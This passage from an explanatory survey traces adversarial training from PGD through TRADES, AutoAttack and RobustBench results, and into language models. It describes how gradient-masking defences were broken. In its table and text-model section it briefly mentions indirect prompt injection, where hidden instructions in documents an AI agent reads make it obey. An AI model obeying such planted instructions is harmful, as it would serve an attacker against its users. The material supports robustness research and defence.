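| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Both FGSM-trained networks did better on FGSM examples than on clean images, which is a sign of label leaking, and they got every image wrong under PGD. At this radius, one-step training did worse against a multi-step attack than standard training, which left a few images correct.

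Widening the PGD-trained network mainly improved its accuracy on clean images, which rose by 7.9 percentage points. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose by only 2.1 points. The gain in clean accuracy made up for some of what the narrow network had lost through adversarial training.

### Results on digits and photographs

The wide PGD-trained network classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. With standard training, the same network classified 95.2% of clean photographs correctly and almost none under attack. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". Accuracy fell less when the attacker didn't have the network's parameters. It was 64.2% when the perturbations were computed on a separately trained copy and 86.0% when they were computed on a copy with standard training.

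The MNIST results were much better. At a perturbation radius of 0.3, the network trained with 40 attack steps of size 0.01 scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts, the strongest attack tested. With standard training, the same architecture scored 99.2% on clean digits but dropped to 6.4% even under the weaker FGSM attack.

The MNIST network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to see how it worked. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. These filters copied the image but set every pixel below some threshold to zero. If a pixel is far enough below the threshold, no change within the attack radius can raise it above zero in the copy. This suits MNIST's nearly black-and-white digits, but photographs have many intermediate brightness values, so success on MNIST was probably weak evidence about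 how the method would do on photographs. The thresholds also didn't fully explain the network's robustness. When the researchers built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

The protection also had a clear limit. Accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply at radii slightly above 0.3, the value used in training.

### What a small worst-case loss guarantees

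The min-max objective can give a guarantee that testing against known attacks cannot. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If the network misclassifies an input, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69. An image whose worst-case loss is below 0.69 therefore keeps its correct label under every allowed perturbation, including those from attacks not yet invented. If the average worst-case loss across images is 0.07, an attacker can succeed on at most about 10% of them, because each success has a loss of at least 0.69.

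PGD finds only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a model's accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on its accuracy under the best possible attack. The tutorial chapter contrasts this with convex relaxations, which replace the network with a simpler approximation and compute a loss that no perturbation can exceed. Training with these upper bounds can produce provably robust networks, but the chapter reports that training on attacks gives better accuracy in practice, both on clean inputs and under the best available attacks.

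Later attacks showed that PGD had overestimated the accuracy of these particular networks under attack, but only by a point or two. In *MNIST Challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) publicly invited other researchers to attack an MNIST network trained this way. Once the parameters were public, 100-step PGD with 50 restarts left it with 89.62% accuracy, which became the starting mark. The best attack, from August 2021, reduced this to 88.00%, or 162 fewer correct digits out of 10,000. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, lists their model at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and the top-ranked model at 73.71%.

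Part of the gap arises because PGD maximises cross-entropy, and a higher cross-entropy doesn't always give the attacker a wrong label. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each, while a second gives the correct class 0.45 and one other class 0.55. The cross-entropy is 0.92 for the first and 0.80 for the second, so an attacker maximising cross-entropy picks the first, and the network still answers correctly. Cevher traces the problem to cross-entropy being an upper bound on the error. Lowering the bound forces the error down, which is what a trainer needs, but raising it, as the attacker does, needn't cause any errors.

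*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives the trainer and the attacker different goals. The trainer still minimises cross-entropy, while the attacker tries each wrong class in turn and maximises the margin between that class's score and the correct one's. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora have the attacker maximise a lower bound on the error, and prove that the PGD search then converges for two-layer networks.

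The difference is still measurable on recent networks. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) compared versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. On one CIFAR-10 network, the version using cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 70.28%, while a version that targeted wrong classes one at a time reduced it to 67.29% but took about seven times as long. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the figures were 37.43% and 31.28%. Plain cross-entropy PGD can therefore overstate robust accuracy by several points even when nothing is wrong with the network's gradients.

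### Defences that hid their gradients

PGD works only if the gradient shows which way the loss rises, and many other defences spoiled the gradient. A defence can do this without removing the adversarial examples, which researchers call gradient masking. One-step training masks gradients by accident, through the bends it creates around each image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined defences whose design made masking unavoidable.

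"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as resistant to an attacker who knows the network's parameters. It excluded defences with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits set in each defence's own paper.

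Some defences used an operation that has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but replaced it with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. This gradient was slightly wrong, but good enough over many steps. For defences that compress an image or clean it up, they could often leave the defence out of the gradient computation, because its output is so similar to its input.

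Other defences added randomness, so the gradient for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. The attackers averaged the gradient over many draws. One defence resized each image at random and padded its edges. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally "impossible". Averaging reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Defences could also pass the image through a long chain of computations, in which gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Defense-GAN, for example, replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues showed that the network can itself produce adversarial images, so even a perfect replacement step wouldn't remove them. In practice the step is imperfect, which happened to spoil this attack. They had to use an approximate gradient instead, and that attack succeeded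 on 45% of images.

| Defence | What it does | Test images | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns pixel values into ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Randomisation | Resizes and pads the image at random | ImageNet | 0% |
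| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distance from neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generated one | MNIST | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds examples made on an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 15% |
| PGD adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

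The rows aren't all comparable, because the robustness claims cover different images and radii. The CIFAR-10 radius was 0.031, or about 8/255, except for cascade adversarial training, whose 15% was measured at about half that radius. PGD adversarial training scores over 70% at the smaller radius.

The original claims held up only for the two forms of adversarial training, and of those only PGD training offered much robustness. Athalye and colleagues' attacks on it succeeded on more than half the photographs, which was about the failure rate its developers had reported.

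Of the broken defences, PixelDefend added nothing to an adversarially trained network, and thermometer encoding made one less robust. The network with thermometer encoding had been trained on examples from a modified PGD that could handle the encoding, and its reported accuracy was 80%. The new attack cut this to 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The modified PGD was weak, so the network had learned to resist only weak perturbations.

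Athalye and colleagues also listed checks for masked gradients. One-step attacks shouldn't beat multi-step ones, and attacks computed on a substitute network shouldn't beat those that use the real parameters. Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples where gradient attacks fail. A larger radius should make attacks more successful, and with no limit on the perturbation they should always succeed. Thermometer encoding failed one of these checks in its designers' own results, where perturbations computed on another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack reduced it only to 80%. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network passes both comparisons between attacks, since PGD lowers its accuracy more than FGSM does, and direct attacks lower it more than those computed on another network. Plots in the tutorial chapter are consistent with these results. Around one digit, the loss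 of an adversarially trained MNIST network is almost flat both along the gradient and in a random direction, while that of a network with standard training climbs steeply.

Athalye and colleagues note that a network adversarially trained against changes capped per pixel has only limited robustness when the attacker's changes are limited in another way, such as by a cap on the total change.

Their main advice was to test every new defence with an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of how the defence works. Most researchers accepted this principle but found it difficult to apply. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen newer defences from leading conferences and broke them all, although the designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

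## 2018 to 2026: robustness gained on images, and its cost

Networks trained with PGD adversarial training withstood the attacks of 2018, but they were worse at classifying ordinary photographs and took many times as much computation to train as standard networks. Most later work on images has aimed for more robustness with less loss of accuracy and less computation.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

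Adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training data is scarce. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found this on small samples of MNIST, where the perturbed images acted as useful extra data. The benefit shrank as they added training images, and eventually the robust networks became less accurate on clean images than standard ones. The researchers suspected that the classification task itself might be the cause, so they constructed an artificial task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust.

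The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has one reliable feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } 0.95\\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

Each weak feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a mean of $\eta$ or $-\eta$, depending on the label. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ = 0.03, the sign of a single one gives the correct label only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01, a third of the mean, so the sign of the average is correct 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is correct only 95% of the time, so a standard classifier will rely on the average.

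An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature towards the wrong class, moving its mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

Using both kinds of feature doesn't help much. On clean data, the reliable feature contradicts the weak ones for about 5% of inputs, and the weak ones are then correct. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can afford errors on only 1% of inputs, so it can side with the reliable feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. Under attack, the reliable feature is correct and contradicts the weak ones for 95% of inputs, which look just like the conflicts in clean data. The classifier still sides with the reliable feature at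 most a fifth of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. With $p$ for the probability that the reliable feature is correct, the general bound is

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(1-\text{clean accuracy}\big)$$

At 96% clean accuracy, for example, robust accuracy is at most 76%. This bound applies to every classifier, no matter how much training data is available.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that robustness in this task depends on the training method. Standard training produces a linear classifier that scores above 99% on clean inputs and below 1% under attack, while adversarial training produces one that scores 95% on both. They saw a similar pattern with linear classifiers on MNIST. Standard training gave weight to pixels that barely correlated with the label, and adversarial training gave those pixels none. Standard training on only the well-correlated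 pixels also produced a robust classifier. The task in the proof shows how a trade-off could be unavoidable for photographs, but doesn't prove that it is.

### TRADES: choosing a point on the trade-off

If a trainer has to give up some clean accuracy, it helps to control how much. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting the robust error, the share of inputs on which an attack can succeed, into two parts:

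$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that a perturbation can push across its decision boundary. For example, the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2% under 20-step PGD, so its boundary error was 41.5%.

Lowering a classifier's clean error can raise its robust error. Suppose inputs lie on a line and the correct label alternates every $\epsilon$. A perfect classifier has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can always move an input into the next interval. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a clean error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because it has no boundary for an attacker to push inputs across.

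Their training method, TRADES, has a separate loss term for each part:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second compares the network's output on the perturbed image $x'$ with its output on the clean one, and pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. PGD training uses only the loss between the perturbed image's output and the correct label. TRADES also finds its perturbations with PGD, but starts from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the clean image itself the two outputs are identical and the second term's gradient is zero.

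The weight $1/\lambda$ controls how much the trainer pays for stable outputs. Zhang and colleagues varied it on a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, and tested each version on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD at a radius of 0.031, about 8/255:

| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
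| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight rises, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.4 added 15 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points, while raising it from 3 to 5 added only one point and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1. On MNIST, over the same range of weights and at a radius of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point.

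A wide network trained with TRADES at a weight of 6 scored 84.92% on clean photographs and 56.61% under 20-step PGD. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.30% on clean photographs and 47.04% under the same attack.

### Is the trade-off avoidable?

People recognise both clean and perturbed photographs, which suggests that a classifier could do well on both. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. If so, a robust network has to give up some of the features that make standard networks accurate.

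The trainer may also have too few images for the network to learn both tasks. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes robust self-training, which makes up for the shortage with unlabelled images. A standard network first predicts their labels. The trainer then trains a new network on the labelled and unlabelled images, and can use the TRADES loss on both. The second term of that loss needs no labels.

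Results on RobustBench suggest that a shortage of training data explains much of the loss in accuracy. Two entries from October 2020 come from the same work and use the same network design, but one was also trained on extra photographs. These raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. Since both rose this much, the network trained without the extra photographs was well short of any trade-off limit set by the task itself.

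A theoretical result from October 2026 also suggests that robustness need not greatly reduce accuracy on clean data. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied two-class problems with no restriction on the shape of the classifier. They compared the decision boundary that is best under attack with the one that is best on clean data. The distance between the two is at most a constant times $\epsilon$ if the clean boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ if it has corners.

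Morris and colleagues contrast this with Tsipras and colleagues' result, which they describe as concerning linear classifiers, although Tsipras and colleagues' theorem covers all classifiers. The two results are compatible, because a small shift of the boundary can change many labels if many inputs lie close to it. In the example with 10,000 weak features, nearly all inputs are close enough for the attacker to push them across. When the trainer has only a finite sample, the number of examples the new guarantee needs grows at least as fast as $(1/\epsilon)^{1.5d}$ for inputs with $d$ values. For CIFAR-10 photographs at $\epsilon = 8/255$, that is a number with almost 7,000 digits, so the guarantee is of little use for working out how much accuracy a network trained on 50,000 photographs must lose.

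*Robust Alignment*, from April 2026, attributes some of the loss in clean accuracy to the training method. Its experiments on CIFAR-10 focus on training images so close to the decision boundary that an attack succeeds within a tenth of the usual radius. Shrinking or removing the perturbations of these images during training affected clean accuracy but hardly changed the network's final robustness. Shrinking the perturbations of the other images reduced robustness far more. Full-strength perturbations of the images near the boundary therefore lower clean accuracy and seem to add almost no robustness.

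The proposed method uses a small, fixed perturbation for these images and trains the network to respond consistently to blends of differently augmented copies of an image. On three sets of photographs, it balanced clean and robust accuracy better than four standard methods and 14 more recent ones. This suggests that trainers have been losing some accuracy unnecessarily, though the data may still impose a trade-off.

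A trainer can also combine two finished networks. MixedNUTS, a 2024 entry on RobustBench, blends the outputs of a standard network and a robust one, and reaches 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. The best single network with the same design as the robust one reaches 93.25% and 70.69%. The blend gains about two points of clean accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy, but it has to run both networks on every image.

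### Robust overfitting

Standard networks usually keep improving on new images, or at least don't get worse, when training continues long after they have fitted the training set. Adversarially trained networks do get worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated PGD training on CIFAR-10 and tested the network throughout. Robust accuracy peaked shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, the size of the parameter steps. It then declined, even though the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every set of images they tried:

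| Images | Radius | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the network from the point in training where it did best. With it, plain PGD training reached 56.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the 56.6% Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. The TRADES result also depended on early stopping, and fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES to the end. They concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the improvements credited to new training methods since 2017.

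Both figures are slightly too high because they come from the point in training that scored best on the test images. A trainer should choose that point using separate validation images. The comparison still seems fair, since both methods had the same advantage. On RobustBench, PGD training with early stopping scores 53.42% and TRADES 53.08%, although the PGD network is twice as wide.

Rice and colleagues also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights, larger networks and several kinds of data augmentation. None of these alone worked better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images was the one partial exception. It gave better networks at some points in training, but the results varied widely from one point to the next.

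### Computing cost and one-step shortcuts

Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. PGD training with $K$ steps needs $K+1$ gradients per batch, while standard training needs one. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps on CIFAR-10, which takes 11 times as much computation as standard training. This is consistent with their remark that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower.

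Two shortcuts from 2019 and 2020 reduce the computation to around that of standard training, or about twice as much per batch. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) describes both. The first, free adversarial training, computes gradients for both the perturbation and the parameters in each backward pass, and updates both at once. PGD uses its attack steps only to improve the perturbation. Free training repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up, and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the training set. The drawback is that each perturbation is slightly out of date, because the parameters have changed since the gradient was computed.

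The second shortcut, fast adversarial training, returns to FGSM but starts from a random point within the radius. The random start makes the training perturbations more varied than those of plain FGSM, which had left networks with no robustness at a radius of 8/255. Fast adversarial training needs two gradient computations per batch.

In the April 2026 copy of RobustBench, the shortcuts score less than three points below the original PGD training. Free training has 41.47% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% for PGD training on the same network design. Fast training has 43.21% on a much smaller network. Early stopping has since raised PGD training well above 44%, so these comparisons understate how much robustness the shortcuts lose.

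Fast training can also fail abruptly, a problem researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy under PGD collapses, often to almost nothing, while accuracy on the one-step perturbations stays high. This happened to the network mentioned earlier that scored 76.62% under FGSM and zero under PGD. Rice and colleagues treat catastrophic overfitting as separate from robust overfitting, which occurs even under the attack used in training.

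One cause is the bending of the loss that Tramèr and colleagues had found in one-step training. The full one-step perturbation may then be harmless while a point partway along the same line fools the network. Several remedies address this directly:

- Some methods change the step size. One checks points along the step and trains on a more harmful one, and another adapts the step to each image.
- Some start the search from a better point, such as the perturbation found for the same image in the previous pass through the data, or from stronger random noise.
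- Some add a penalty to the loss when the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point nearby have different directions, since a single step is reliable only if the two agree.

You and Lee's own method replaces the training loss with an upper bound. Let $z$ be the network's class scores for the clean image and $z'$ its scores for the perturbed one. The cross-entropy loss curves upwards as the scores change, but its curvature is never more than one half, so

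$$L(z') \;\le\; L(z) + (z'-z)^\top\nabla_z L(z) + \tfrac14\,\|z'-z\|_2^2$$

The first term on the right is the loss on the clean image. The second is large when the perturbation moves the scores in a direction that raises the loss, and the third penalises any movement of the scores. Lowering the bound therefore makes the network's output change less when an image is perturbed slightly. You and Lee report that this improves the robustness of existing one-step methods with little extra training time.

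### AutoAttack and why a fixed test matters

The broken defences of 2018 had shown that a weak attack can make a defence look better than it is. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set out to measure all robust classifiers in the same way, with AutoAttack. In an earlier large comparison, AutoAttack had found lower robust accuracy than the original publications reported in almost every case.

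AutoAttack has fixed settings, so nobody can tune it, deliberately or by accident, to suit a particular network. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises the cross-entropy loss.
2. The same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which compares class scores and aims at specific wrong classes. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, so a network can't hide its gradients by being extremely confident.
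3. Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
4. Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all of these attacks. The TRADES network that scored 56.61% under 20-step PGD scores 53.08% under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out one of the attacks, Fast Adaptive Boundary, because it was much less effective than the others on the networks tested.

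Testing every defence with AutoAttack makes results comparable, but a defence can score misleadingly well if it suits AutoAttack's weaknesses, whether by accident or by design. The RobustBench website therefore restricts the kinds of model it ranks, flags results that look unreliable, and invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks. It ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy found in any accepted test.

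The choice of attack can change which model ranks first. MeanSparse, from 2024, adds an operation to an already adversarially trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. When applied to the top-ranked network, it appeared to raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that used an approximate gradient for the added operation, as Athalye and colleagues had done with other defences, reduced this to 73.10%, below the original network's accuracy. A 2021 entry based on differential equations dropped further, from 71.28% to 64.20%.

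### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

RobustBench has also tested older networks with AutoAttack, so its figures can show progress since 2018. The table gives the best-known accuracies at a radius of 8/255 from the April 2, 2026 copy of RobustBench. TRADES used a slightly smaller radius of 0.031. The first number in a network's name is its number of layers, and the second is its width relative to a basic design.

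| Year | Network | Images added to the training set | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 (PGD training) | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 (TRADES) | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
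| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million synthetic | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points between 2018 and 2020, and by about 8 between 2020 and 2024. No later entry had beaten the 2024 network by April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists it first in June 2026. Even this network misclassifies more than a quarter of the test photographs under attack.

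In the cleanest comparison, extra data made the largest difference, with additional photographs adding 8.7 points of robust accuracy to the 2020 network. Collecting suitable photographs is slow and expensive, so researchers began generating them. According to Zhao and colleagues, the 2021 work with 100 million images used diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise, and the 2023 work used an improved version of them.

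The quality of the synthetic images seems to matter more than their number. A WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38% with 100 million images from 2021 and 67.31% with 20 million from the better generators of 2023. Other training details also changed, so the generators may not account for all of the gain. A large supply of images probably also reduces robust overfitting, because the network trains on each one fewer times.

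Larger networks help mainly when there is enough data to train them. Without extra images, the 2020 work reached 56.82% robust accuracy with a WideResNet-34-20 and 57.14% with the much deeper WideResNet-70-16. With a million synthetic images, a 2021 method reached 56.66% with a small 18-layer network, 60.73% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 64.20% with a WideResNet-70-16. Increasing the depth to 106 layers added only 0.4 points.

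Growing a network during adversarial training may also make it more robust. In *GRAPE*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with a small network and added capacity as it trained. The final network had the same design as an ordinary ResNet-18 and scored 56.52% under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.70% for one trained at full size from the start. When they instead added capacity according to how heavily each part of the network was used, they reached 56.94% with 21% fewer parameters. Their method also smooths the loss around the current parameters, so growth may not explain the whole improvement.

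*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which produced the top entry, fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from network size and the number and quality of the images. The curves rise slowly and level off at about 90%, so more computation alone would not produce a perfectly robust classifier. Human accuracy on the perturbed images also levelled off near 90%, because some perturbations had changed what the small photographs appeared to show. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from the test, which assumes that perturbations never change the correct label.

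Clean accuracy has recovered as robustness has improved. The top network classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly, about one point below the 94.78% of the standard network that RobustBench lists for comparison. The comparison favors the top network, which is much larger and, unlike the standard network, was trained with synthetic images.

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss more systematically for 186 robust models. The 98 models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 averaged 12.0 points below the best standard classifier and 7.6 points below standard networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap between similar designs was 17.5 points, and on ImageNet, at the smaller radius of 4/255, it was 8.5.

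The larger gaps exist partly because the standard models had better designs and trained on huge collections of extra images, so the comparison between similar designs better estimates the accuracy lost to robustness. That estimate is still rough, because about half of the matches use a related design where Bunzel had no figure for the exact one, and many of the robust models trained on extra or synthetic images that the standard ones lacked. A robust model beat its standard counterpart in only two cases, both by 0.4 points.

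There has been less progress on harder image datasets. On CIFAR-100, the highest robust accuracy listed on RobustBench in April 2026 was 42.66% against perturbations of up to 8/255. The same model had a clean accuracy of 75.22%.

### Other kinds of perturbation

All the CIFAR-10 figures above are for attacks with a cap on the change to each colour value. Athalye and colleagues noted that networks trained against such attacks have only limited robustness when the cap is on the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With a cap of 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, an attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2.3/255 each, which is within the range covered by training at 8/255. But the attacker can also change a single value by 127/255, or four values by about 64/255 each, and training at 8/255 never includes changes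 that large.

Training with a limit of 0.5 on the total change also doesn't cover every perturbation allowed by a limit of 8/255 per value. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a total change of about 1.7, more than three times the 0.5 limit.

*Auto-ART* (2026) describes tests of ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench under both kinds of limit and a third, which caps the sum of the absolute changes. The models' robust accuracies at 8/255 ranged from 43.21% to 70.69%. The paper concludes that testing under several limits reveals failures that testing under one misses. So a model's rank at 8/255 does not reliably predict how well it will resist an attacker who can make larger changes to fewer pixels.

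Adversarially trained networks also gain some robustness to perturbations they were not trained on, according to studies cited on the RobustBench website. A trainer who knows what other changes to expect can include them in training. Rice and colleagues point to earlier work that extended PGD training to rotations and other image transformations, to different measures of perturbation size, and to several kinds of perturbation at once. The trainer still has to choose the perturbations in advance.

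## 2020 to 2026: the same method on text, speech recognition and network traffic

The min-max objective also works on data other than images, but a trainer has to decide which changes the attacker may make, how to measure the damage, and how to search for the worst case. These choices can vary a lot even for images. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) trained vision networks on computer-generated scenes and let the attacker vary the layout, lighting and poses instead of the pixels. Their method searches by repeated trials, without gradients, and it lowered the worst error they could find by a factor of 2.11 on average.

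| Data | What the attacker may change | What the loss measures | Usual search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Each colour value, by up to 8/255 | Wrong labels | Gradient steps |
| Text inside a model | The numbers that stand for each word | Wrong next words or rankings | Gradient steps |
| Written text | Some of the words | Wrong rankings | Trying candidate words |
| Documents read by an AI agent | Any text in the part they control | Obeying a hidden instruction | A language model that proposes and revises |
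| Speech | Each value of the sound wave, slightly | Wrong words or wrong speaker | Gradient steps |
| Network traffic | Measurements of each connection | Attacks that pass as normal | Gradient steps or repeated queries |

It is also harder to change text or network traffic while making sure the correct answer stays the same. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and altering a few measurements can produce a record of a network connection that could never exist.

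### Words and the numbers behind them

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's colour value can be changed from 100 to 101. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, each embedding has 768 numbers. The loss has a gradient with respect to these numbers, so a trainer can run PGD on them much as on pixels. However, the perturbed numbers almost never match the embedding of a real token, so they don't correspond to text that anyone could type.

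Trainers who use this method hope that a model that can handle these inputs, which no real text could produce, will also handle real changes of wording. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which this robustness did carry over to attacks made of real text. That work used embeddings because searching over real text takes so much computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token passage allows about five million single-token swaps.

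Gradients can narrow down a search over real words too. Let $e$ be a token's embedding and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to it. Replacing the token with one whose embedding is $e'$ changes the loss by approximately

$$(e'-e)^\top g$$

HotFlip applies the linear approximation behind FGSM to words, using it to shortlist promising swaps. Two words are usually too far apart for the approximation to be reliable, so the search then has to run the model on the shortlisted texts. Other searches try synonyms, or use another language model to find words that fit the sentence.

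### One skill kept, another weakened

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, used PGD on embeddings to study how adversarial training changes a language model's internals. The experiment further trained seven copies of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on the same billion tokens in the same order. One copy had standard training as a control, and the other six had ten-step PGD at various strengths. At the strongest setting, PGD could move each embedding by up to a tenth of the average embedding's length, and the perturbed text supplied half the loss.

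The attack raised the control's loss by 1.642 but the most robust copy's by 0.362. Elimadi also checked for masked gradients and found little sign of them in the most robust copy, where one-step and ten-step attacks produced losses that differed by only 0.041.

Elimadi then tested two skills. The first was completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. The robust copy gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.4% of 1,000 prompts, compared with 99.6% for the control. The second skill was predicting a plausible end year. After "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", a good model gives most of the probability to numbers above 32. The score is the total probability of those numbers minus that of the others, and it was 0.442 for the robust copy, compared with 0.671 for the control. Across the six adversarially trained copies,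 the score fell almost steadily as robustness rose.

Some of the contrast may come from how the two tests are scored. The name test only checks which of two names the model rates as more likely, so a model can become much less confident and still score 99.4%, while any loss of confidence lowers the year score. A trainer who had run only the name test would have concluded that making the model robust had barely hurt its performance.

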